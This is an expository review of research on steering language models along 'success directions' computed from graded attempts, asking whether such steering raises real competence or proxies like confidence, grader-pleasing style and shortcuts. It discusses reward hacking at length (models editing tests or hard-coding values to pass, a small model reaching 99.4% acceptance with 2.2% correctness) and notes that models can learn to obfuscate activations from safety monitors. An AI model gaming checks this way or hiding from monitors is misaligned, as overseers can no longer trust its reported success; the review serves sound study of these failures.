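# Steering language models toward success: does it amplify competence or its proxies?

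## How a success direction is built and used

A language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of computations. Steering alters those numbers while the model runs, which can change what it writes without changing its weights, the parameters set by training. In one version, researchers have the model attempt many tasks, mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, and calculate the average difference in the internal numbers between the two groups. This difference is called a success direction, and adding it to the internal numbers during a new attempt can make a pass more likely.

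Attempts can pass for several reasons, though. The difference between passing and failing attempts may reflect skill, but it may also reflect confidence, a style that pleases graders, or a shortcut that correlated with passing in the data. The calculation doesn't separate these, so steering would amplify whichever are present.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes two things from it and adds each result back in:

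h → h + attention(h)

h → h + MLP(h)

Attention brings in information from other tokens through several parallel units called heads. The MLP is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers in this stream and the intermediate results inside the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

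Steering relies on two things about this design. First, layers add to the stream, so an experimenter can add a vector too, and later layers will compute with it as they do with the rest. Second, many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, so the more of a property a text has, the further its activation lies along that direction. This second idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it holds well for some properties but may fail for others.

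### From graded attempts to a steered model

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, followed the recipe on mathematics problems. They gave a model each training problem once, with a prompt that asked for the answer directly, and stored the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Then they graded each answer against the key. This grade is the outcome label. They averaged the stored activations over the correct answers, averaged them again over the wrong ones, and subtracted:

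v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation for passes and μ₋ the mean for failures, and v is the difference in means. Dutta and colleagues computed one such vector for every attention head. Others compute the vector on the whole residual stream.

To steer, the experimenter scales v and adds it to the activation at a chosen layer and token position. A convenient form of the update comes from Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, who carried the method over from language models to robot controllers:

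h′ = h + α · (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v

The bars denote a vector's length, and α is the dose. At α = 0.1, the activation moves by a tenth of its own length. A negative α pushes it the other way. Doses in different papers are not directly comparable, because Dutta and colleagues measure the dose in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. Their doses are about 16 standard deviations in one setting and 26 in another, far outside the range the activations cover without steering.

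The layer and token positions where the vector is added matter as much as the multiplier applied to it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got the strongest effects around layer 13. They added the vector at every token after the prompt, and found that large multipliers spoiled the text. In practice, an experimenter tries several values for each setting and keeps the ones that score best on held-out tasks. The grader therefore influences what the intervention amplifies twice, first through the labels and then through these scores.

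Adding any vector might change a model's score, so careful studies also test a random vector of the same size at the same place. In one test by Dutta and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B solved 40.8% of a set of competition problems unsteered, 45.0% with the correctness direction and 39.7% with a random one. In another test, on grade-school problems, accuracy was 65.0% unsteered, 82.9% with the direction added and 46.8% with its sign reversed. These controls rule out the idea that disturbance alone improves accuracy, but they provide little evidence about what the direction contains, because a direction for confidence or answer format could pass both.

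### Projections, probes and why they differ from a difference in means

The same vector v can also be used to measure how far an activation h extends in its direction. This measure, the projection of h onto v, is the dot product h · v divided by the length of v. Some papers also divide by the length of h, which gives the cosine of the angle between h and v.

If projections run higher on passes than on failures, they can sort attempts. The usual measure of how well they do this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass has a higher projection than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0.

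A probe is another route to a direction. It is a simple classifier that predicts the outcome label from the activation:

P(pass) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predictions fit the labels. Since w has as many entries as h, an experimenter can steer along it too. But w usually points somewhere else than v. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that with unlimited data, and with the same spread in both classes, a logistic probe's weights point along

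w ∝ C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary within each class. Multiplying by its inverse amounts, roughly, to dividing by variance.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, A and B. Passes average 2 higher than failures on A, which has a variance of 4, and 0.1 higher on B, which has a variance of 0.01. Both gaps equal one standard deviation, so A and B predict success equally well. The difference in means is (2, 0.1), which is nearly all A, while the probe's weights are proportional to (0.5, 10), which is nearly all B. Steering along the probe would therefore mainly change B, which normally varies little and which the model may not use.

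Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work this out for probes fitted by least squares. They take the principal components of the activations, which are directions that vary independently in the data, and derive the weight on each one:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a component that barely varies can get a very large weight from a slight accidental correlation. With a very large penalty, the variance no longer matters and the covariance alone determines the probe's direction. For a label coded 1 for pass and 0 for fail, that covariance is the difference in means multiplied by a constant, so the heavily penalised probe points in the same direction as the difference in means.

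Their experiment used the birth years of well-known people in Llama-2-7B. They replaced the component of one person's activation along a direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted birth decade changed to match the second person's. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. Using a penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1. An intermediate penalty worked best, so the result does not show that the difference in means is the best choice either.

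In tests on truthfulness, the difference in means mostly works better than probe weights. Marks and Tegmark tried to make models treat false statements as true, and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model accepts a false statement as confidently as a true one. With directions fitted on sentences about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary, LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.13 with the probe and 0.77 with the difference in means. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. In the robot study by Lei and colleagues, however, probe weights did slightly better on average.

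### Where the method came from

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces steering vectors back to image generators, in which adding a vector could put a smile on a face, and to arithmetic on word vectors. Early attempts with language models used a separate classifier to adjust the activations, or searched for a useful vector by gradient descent. In 2023 several groups instead computed the vector by subtracting one set of activations from another.

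Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, contrasted true with false answers and shifted the activations of a few dozen attention heads along the resulting direction. On LLaMA-7B, a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 30.5% to 42.3% when the direction was the difference in means, to 34.8% when it was the probe weights and to 31.2% when it was random. Turner and colleagues built a direction from only two prompts, "Love" and "Hate". When they added the difference between the prompts' activations, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the wider field and divided it into reading representations and controlling them.

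Most later work copies the version by Panickssery and colleagues, contrastive activation addition, which was first released in December 2023 and published at a conference in 2024. They averaged the differences in activations over hundreds of pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended in the letter of the answer that showed the wanted behaviour and the other ended in the other letter. The pairs help because the same questions appear on both sides, so whatever the question itself contributes cancels out. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that averaging the paired differences gives exactly the same vector as subtracting the two class means, so the advantage doesn't come from the formula.

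Success directions often give that up. The mathematics study contrasted problems that the model solved with problems that it failed, so the vector also captured whatever separates easy problems from hard ones. Someone chose "Love" and "Hate" as the concepts to contrast, but with outcome labels the experimenter chooses only the test, and the contrast picks up whatever passes it.

### Reward hacking and proxies

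Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a function and checks the result with a file of automatic tests. The model can make the tests pass by repairing the function, by changing the expected result in the test file, or by writing code that only returns the exact values needed to pass. All three attempts get the same outcome label.

The last two are reward hacking, also called gaming or cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) defines it as scoring well on a proxy objective without achieving what the designers intended. The paper uses coding tasks whose tests had been deliberately garbled so that only a hack could pass. Qwen3.5-27B hacked successfully in 42 of the 103 transcripts. If a success direction were computed from tasks like these, all of its positive examples would be cheating. Ordinary tasks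 produce a mix of honest and dishonest passes, usually in unknown proportions.

For a success direction, a proxy is any feature that accompanies success in the data but that the designer does not want more of. Cheating is the most extreme example. An early, milder example comes from Li and colleagues, who point out that a model can get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "no comment" to every question, so they also scored informativeness.

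Confidence is an obvious candidate for a proxy for competence. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction from a guessing game in which the model received +1 or −1 for each try. Steering Qwen3-8B along it made the model more confident in its answers and less likely to go back and correct itself. A direction built from success feedback can therefore raise or lower a model's confidence, whether or not that confidence is deserved.

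When a person or another model does the grading, a success direction may also capture style, because the labels reflect the grader's taste as well as the quality of the work. Automatic graders also make mistakes. Li and colleagues had people check the fine-tuned GPT-3 judges in their study and found that the judges slightly overrated truthfulness.

Shortcut features, such as the format of an answer, are harder to judge. Dutta and colleagues report that correct answers tended to open with the word "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, and they chose which heads to steer by how strongly each one favoured the openings of correct answers. Steered models began with "To" and then worked the problem out in a few lines. Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 66.8% to 83.7%, while asking the same model to reason step by step gave 83.4%. Most likely, the vector got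 the model to write out working that the prompt had discouraged. Steering did produce more correct answers, but through a feature that is not itself mathematical skill.

The central question is whether a larger dose raises the pass rate by increasing competence or by increasing the confidence, pleasing style and shortcuts that happened to accompany competence in the sample. An experiment can answer this only with cases where competence and these proxies lead to different outputs.

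### Monitoring, steering and training

Researchers put a success direction to three uses, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

One way to use a success direction is to read the model's projection onto it. A monitor can use the projection to flag attempts that seem to be going wrong. A selector can draw several candidate outputs and keep the one with the best score, as Lei and colleagues did in one comparison with sixteen candidate actions per step. In both cases the model generates its outputs without steering, and the projection only needs to correlate with success.

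Researchers can steer along a success direction, but this works only if the model's later computations respond to it in the right way, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle and predicted from its activations whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC that reached about 0.94 by the end of an attempt. They then steered with probe weights, with differences in means and with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers likelier. None of these helped consistently. In one typical setting with 256 test problems, steering with the difference in means fixed 5 answers and broke 4. The model was tiny and the task artificial, so larger models may behave differently.

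Researchers can also train the model to raise the projection by making it part of the reward. Training reinforces any weight change that raises the projection, including changes that break the link between the projection and success. Meek and colleagues warn against exposing safety monitors to this kind of pressure, since capable models can learn to obfuscate their activations. They used their own probes only at inference time.

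## What theory says the contrast can contain

A success direction is the difference between two averages, so simple algebra shows what it contains. Predicting its effect on a running model is harder, because the effect also depends on later layers.

### How features enter the vector

Suppose an activation is a sum of features, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. Each feature has a direction f and is present in some amount x:

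h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + remainder

The difference in means is then

v = d₁f₁ + d₂f₂ + … + difference in the average remainder

Here d₁ is the average of x₁ in passes minus its average in failures, and so on for the other features. The vector therefore contains every feature whose average differs between passes and failures, in proportion to the difference. This holds whether the feature caused the passes or only occurred alongside them. A feature that every pass needs, such as writing in the right programming language, cancels out if it is just as common in failures.

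Imagine a set of coding attempts in which a sound method appears in 70% of passes and 40% of failures, and a polished style in 80% of passes and 30% of failures. Each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. If the directions for method (m) and style (s) have equal length and are at right angles, then

v = (0.7 − 0.4)m + (0.8 − 0.3)s = 0.3m + 0.5s

Steering along v adds 1.67 units of style for every unit of method. Adding one full unit of method therefore adds more style than any natural attempt contains. The ratio also depends on how strongly the model represents each feature. If the style direction were twice as long, the ratio would be 3.33.

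Now suppose that 20% of the passes are test edits, attempts that changed the test file and left the faulty code alone. The average over passes is then a weighted average of honest passes and hacks. With q for the share of passes that are hacks,

v = (1 − q)(μ_honest − μ₋) + q(μ_hack − μ₋)

Let the percentages above describe the honest passes, and let the test edits resemble failures in method and style. If no failure involved a test edit, and c is the direction for test editing, then

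v = 0.8(0.3m + 0.5s) + 0.2c = 0.24m + 0.40s + 0.20c

The hacking component is now almost as large as the method component. Failed attempts to cheat would shrink it. If a quarter of the failures were failed test edits, the coefficient of c would be 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and steering would push slightly away from test editing. The sign depends on whether cheating is more common in passes than in failures, so even a dataset with a lot of cheating could produce a vector that discourages it.

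Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, added an unwanted feature to their data to test how much of it a steering vector would pick up. They built vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for the target. They then rebuilt the data so that about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, where 1 means parallel. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept, fluency and following the instruction, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

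That repair requires knowing which feature to delete. Xenos and colleagues also offer a filter that needs no topic labels, which reached 0.543. It removes directions along which the other concepts vary more than the target does. It would probably fail against test edits that occur only in passes, because only passes vary along the hacking direction.

### How later layers respond

Adding v changes the output only as far as the later layers respond to it. For a small step, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

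change in output ≈ α · Jv

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output score changes per small change in each entry of the activation. In the example, Jv = 0.24Jm + 0.40Js + 0.20Jc, so each feature's effect is its amount in the vector multiplied by the later layers' response to it. The graded attempts determine the amounts but provide no information about the responses.

Suppose a model without steering honestly solves half of some new tasks and edits no tests. Suppose too that a full unit of method would let it solve every task, if later layers respond to method at all, and that a full unit of test editing would make it edit the tests every time. One step along v then gives these results:

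| Later layers respond to | Pass rate | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 50% | 50% |
| Method only | 62% | 62% |
| Test editing only | 60% | 40% |
| Method and test editing | 70% | 50% |

The same vector can therefore help, harm or have no effect. In the last row, the pass rate rises by 20 points, but the model solves no more tasks than before.

A feature can be prominent in the vector but do nothing for correctness if it only shares a cause with success. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising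 a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. This distinction matches the difference between an inert vector and a harmful one, although their proof is not about activations.

The approximation with J holds only for small steps. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of larger doses in a simplified transformer and checks the predictions on eleven language models. As the dose grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. In the simplified model, the tokens that most strongly distinguish the positive examples from the negative ones are an exception, and their probability keeps rising until they crowd out the rest. With a success direction, those would be the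 tokens most typical of passes, which could belong to a stock opening phrase as easily as to good reasoning.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and paired attempts

Researchers often compute a success direction from a pool of different tasks. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the model passes 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, then easy tasks make up 75% of the passes and 12.5% of the failures. Whatever marks a task as easy enters the vector with a weight of 0.625, about twice the weight of method in the first example. This would happen even if the model worked the same way on every attempt. Steering along this component might make the model treat a hard task as an easy one, and it is not clear that this would help.

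A contrast can contain information about success before the model has answered. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) computed a difference in means from activations at the last token of trivia questions, and this direction predicted success on other kinds of factual question. On questions about which country a city is in, its AUROC was 5 to 18 points above their best baseline, and the baselines included the model's own stated confidence. The direction did not generalize to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Models that sometimes answered "I don't know" tended to do so when the projection onto the direction was low, so the direction probably contains confidence as well as difficulty. Separating confidence from correctness requires questions on which the two disagree, and some of the decoding studies include such questions.

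The confound can be as simple as the date a question asks about. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that combine easy questions about the years before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events. The model gets the early questions right and the late ones wrong, so a classifier for correctness may detect only whether a question mentions 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure early questions that the model gets wrong, and to check whether a classifier given only features of the prompt does just as well.

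Pairing is the more general remedy. Contrasting a pass with a failure on the same task cancels out the task's difficulty, but anything that varies between attempts and correlates with passing remains in the contrast.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested both comparisons on logic puzzles with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Across 1,164 questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline that used token probabilities and simple facts about the question reached 0.681, so difficulty could account for much of the probe's success. When the probe compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty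 can't explain this result because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

Kirin then found another proxy in the pairs: the wrong answer usually came sooner than the right one. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner and 52% of the time otherwise, which is close to guessing. The probe may have been detecting haste. Haste could cause mistakes, so the signal isn't worthless, but detecting haste is not the same as detecting sound reasoning. Steering along directions from Kirin's earlier probes did not improve the model's answers.

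Pairing removes difficulty from the vector, but it can also raise the share of passes that are hacks. In a hypothetical set of 100 coding tasks with ten attempts at each, the model solves 60 tasks honestly every time, solves another 20 honestly half the time, and passes the last 20 only by editing the tests, also half the time. In the pooled data, 100 of the 800 passes are hacks, or 12.5%. To form pairs, the experimenter must drop the 60 tasks that have no failures. Taking one pair from each remaining task gives 40 pairs, and the pass is a hack in 20 of them, or 50%.

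### A formal definition of reward hacking

So far, hacking has meant passing without doing what the designer intended. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a property of two reward functions, the proxy that someone optimises and the true reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

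J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner.

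Such safe proxies are provably rare. Across all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards form an unhackable pair only if one of them is constant and so ranks all policies equally. But useful unhackable pairs exist for any finite set of policies.

The definition of hackability makes no assumption about how one policy turns into another, so it covers steering, where each dose of a vector gives a different policy. A success direction permits hacking over a range of doses if moving from one dose to another raises the pass rate and lowers real correctness. The impossibility result does not rule out a safe outcome for an experimenter who tries five doses, because five policies are a finite set, but confirming that outcome requires a measure of correctness other than the tests. Even if a direction is hackable, a particular increase in dose may do no damage.

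### What pass marks leave open

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how cheating grows when a model trains on imperfect automatic checks. They write p for acceptance, the share of answers that pass, and q for the share of passing answers that are hacks. If the checks never reject a correct answer, then

correctness = p(1 − q)

Acceptance can rise while correctness falls. If p goes from 0.50 to 0.60 and q from 0.30 to 0.45, correctness drops from 0.35 to 0.33. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

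p · (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) · (growth rate of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as passing answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

Moya and colleagues trace the growth of q to two causes. The first, which they call hack bias, is that hacks earn reward and so contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of the passes. The second, leakage, occurs when a weight change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. Leakage can be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh hack bias, the hack share shrinks.

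In simulations of a simple one-step choice problem, the change in correctness depended strongly on the starting share, q. When q began at 0.5, correctness fell throughout the run. When it began at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell. When it began at 0.1, correctness and reward both rose throughout the run.

Moya and colleagues found the same failure in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers revealed the true labels of a quarter of the accepted answers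 and used them to correct the updates, correctness reached 95.2%.

The extra labels are necessary because pass marks alone cannot distinguish correct answers from hacks. Whether every accepted answer in a training run is correct or some are hacks, the checker gives the same marks, so the model receives the same updates and produces the same record. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor working only from this record can detect that hacks exist, and that no method can guarantee that it will reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. These are worst-case results, since they allow every assignment of correctness consistent with the checker's marks. A programmer reading the attempts could rule out many of those assignments, but would be using knowledge that isn't in the tests.

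### From training to steering

The same accounting applies to steering. At each dose, the steered model has an acceptance p and a hack share q, and its correctness is p(1 − q), provided the grader rejects no correct answers. If the grader rejects some, for instance over their format, correctness is higher than p(1 − q).

The limit on detection also applies here. The same pass rates at increasing doses could come from a model that solves more tasks or from one that cheats more. Computing the success direction doesn't help distinguish the two, because researchers derive it from the model's activations and the pass marks, and the record in the proof already includes everything derived from these.

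The conditions under which hacking grows do not carry over to steering. They concern gradients with respect to the model's weights and rely on a loop in which the model keeps learning from its own latest attempts. A researcher normally computes a steering vector once, so the contribution of hacks to it stays the same however the steered model behaves. The idealised training in the proof also never lowers acceptance, while steering often does. The starting shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore do not show how many hacks a steering dataset can tolerate. The loop returns if someone recomputes the vector from steered attempts or uses a probe's score as a training reward.

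### Different vectors with the same effect

If steering works, it is tempting to conclude that the vector represents whatever improved. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this does not follow. Suppose there is a vector v₀ that later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

To a first approximation, v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors in different directions steer the model in the same way. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them is "the" direction for a concept.

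The algebra is sound for small steps and a single prompt. But J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ must have no effect through the later layers on any of them, and the proof assumes without showing that such a vector exists.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments partially support the claim. They built vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the original hardly changed how classifiers rated the outputs, with average differences of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the added vector did affect the later layers. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the output scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of matched length moved them by another 40.9. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that many different vectors can lead to similar ratings for a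 trait than that those vectors produce identical outputs.

Even this weaker finding means that a large part of a success direction v may do nothing when added, so the angle between v and a known confidence or hacking direction doesn't reliably predict the effect of steering. The ignored part can still affect monitoring, because the projection of an activation h onto v + v₀ includes h · v₀. Two vectors that steer identically may therefore rank the same attempts differently.

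### Selecting outputs and pushing activations

Best-of-n selection uses a success direction only to pick the highest-scoring of n unsteered answers, so it can return only answers that the model might have written anyway.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering by adding a difference in means almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a steered activation almost never lands exactly on one. But an activation counts as unreachable even if it is extremely close to one of these points, so the theorem does not imply that small doses of steering do harm.

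The evidence on larger doses is more worrying. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a model's preference for a target concept separately from its ability to answer the prompt coherently. As the dose rose, preference grew steadily and then levelled off. Coherence was highest near a dose of zero and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that the later layers were trained to handle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found a similar problem. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering in a straight line moved the model's outputs away from their natural patterns, while steering along a curve fitted to its usual activations kept them close.

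*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the general problem extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. The sample behind a success direction contains only natural activations, so it provides no evidence about what happens 16 or 26 standard deviations out, where the mathematics study in the previous section steered.

Selection is also limited in how much it can amplify a rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts cheats is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. A selector choosing among 16 attempts therefore cannot return a cheating answer more often than that, even if its score strongly favours cheating. Steering has no comparable ceiling because it changes how often the model cheats per attempt.

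A 15-fold increase is still large, and larger values of n allow more. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item. The more answers the selector compares, the more likely it is to choose one whose score overstates its quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this in practice, with real performance rising and then falling as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

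## Decoding studies in which correctness and self-belief disagree

A model that answers a question correctly will usually also say that its answer is right when asked. A success direction might therefore track the model's opinion of its answers rather than their correctness. Several recent studies have looked for conflict cases, in which the two disagree. Most of these studies only read activations, so they are better evidence about what a direction contains than about what steering along it would do.

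### Four kinds of answer

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, gave every answer two labels. One records whether the answer is correct. The other, self-judgement, records whether the model replies yes or no to the question "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Together they define four cells:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
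|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model had read the question about whether it was correct.

A correctness direction and a self-judgement direction should give opposite rankings only for B and C. The correctness direction should rank B, the correct but rejected answers, above C, the wrong but endorsed ones, and the self-judgement direction should do the reverse. Comparing A with D can't tell the two labels apart, because both directions would rank A higher.

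Lu tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The Math set had 5,549 problems with numerical answers, and the Movies set had 17,856 questions about which actor played a given character. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that had at least one correct and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and had the model judge both. Lu then kept a pair only if the model gave its yes or no a probability of at least 0.7 for both answers. This left 362 to 2,775 questions per model and subject, with 249 to 2,146 conflict cases.

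With μ for the mean activation in each cell, Lu compared three contrasts:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_meta is endorsed answers minus rejected answers, averaged over correct and wrong answers. W_truth is correct answers minus wrong answers, averaged over endorsed and rejected answers. W_mix is the sum of these two, so it combines correctness with self-judgement.

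Lu also computed an ordinary success direction by subtracting the mean of all wrong answers from the mean of all correct ones, without using the self-judgement labels. Each question supplies one correct and one wrong answer, so this paired contrast removes difficulty but not self-judgement. In the Math data, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its correct answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so the success direction includes some of W_meta.

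The same design could test for other proxies. For coding tasks, an experimenter could replace self-judgement with the results of automatic tests. Cell C would then contain hacks, meaning wrong solutions that pass the tests, and cell B would contain correct solutions that fail them. The experimenter would first have to determine, without relying on those tests, which solutions are correct.

### Which answers the directions ranked higher

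Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on conflict cases from the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Success direction ranks C above B | W_meta ranks C above B | W_truth ranks B above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math → Movies | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Movies → Math | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
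| Llama-3.1-8B | Math → Movies | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Movies → Math | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Math → Movies | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Movies → Math | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math → Movies | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Movies → Math | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight tests, the success direction ranked wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones. W_mix usually did the same after the early layers. The self-judgement direction still tracked self-judgement in the new subject every time, but the correctness direction did not track correctness there, scoring below 0.5 in all eight tests.

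A change of subject doesn't fully explain the failure. When Lu tested the directions on held-out questions from the same subject, W_meta scored between 0.649 and 0.915, while W_truth beat chance in only one of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on Math, where W_truth scored 0.693, slightly higher than W_meta.

The pattern also held on two benchmarks that Lu had not used for fitting, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Across 16 combinations of model, source and target, W_meta scored from 0.544 to 0.823 and W_truth from 0.206 to 0.487. In these tests Lu supplied the candidate answers, so the result may not carry over to answers that a model writes freely.

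Lu used the gap between the W_meta and W_truth scores to test several simpler explanations for the same table. In the original data, the gap ranged from 0.138 to 0.761. Wrong but endorsed answers might differ in length from correct but rejected ones, but when Lu matched the two groups on length, the smallest gap was 0.198. The model might also assign the endorsed answers higher probability. After Lu removed what the answer's probability and length could predict, the gaps ranged from 0.180 to 0.751. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels gave gaps around zero, and the real gap was larger than 95% of them in every comparison.

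### Why the correctness direction scored below chance

It would be easy to conclude from these scores that W_truth contains no information about correctness, or has it backwards. Neither follows. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, one that depends mostly on self-judgement and one that depends only on correctness, with these averages:

| Cell | Average activation | Dot product with W_truth |
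|---|---|---|
| A: correct, endorsed | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 |
| B: correct, rejected | (−1.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−2.5, −0.5) | −3 |

The formulas give W_meta = (4, 0) and W_truth = (1, 1). Along W_truth, correctness adds 2 to an answer's score, whether or not the model endorses the answer, and endorsement adds 4. C, which is endorsed but incorrect, therefore ranks above B, which is correct but not endorsed. Using only the second coordinate would rank B above C.

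In an analysis of all four cells that compared answers to the same question, Lu found that projections onto the transferred W_truth rose with correctness (coefficients of 0.098 to 0.226) but rose more with self-judgement (0.347 to 0.685). W_truth therefore contains some information about correctness, but it overlaps with the self-judgement direction, and self-judgement has the larger effect on the activations. Lu studied only directions built from averages, so another kind of probe might better separate correctness from self-judgement.

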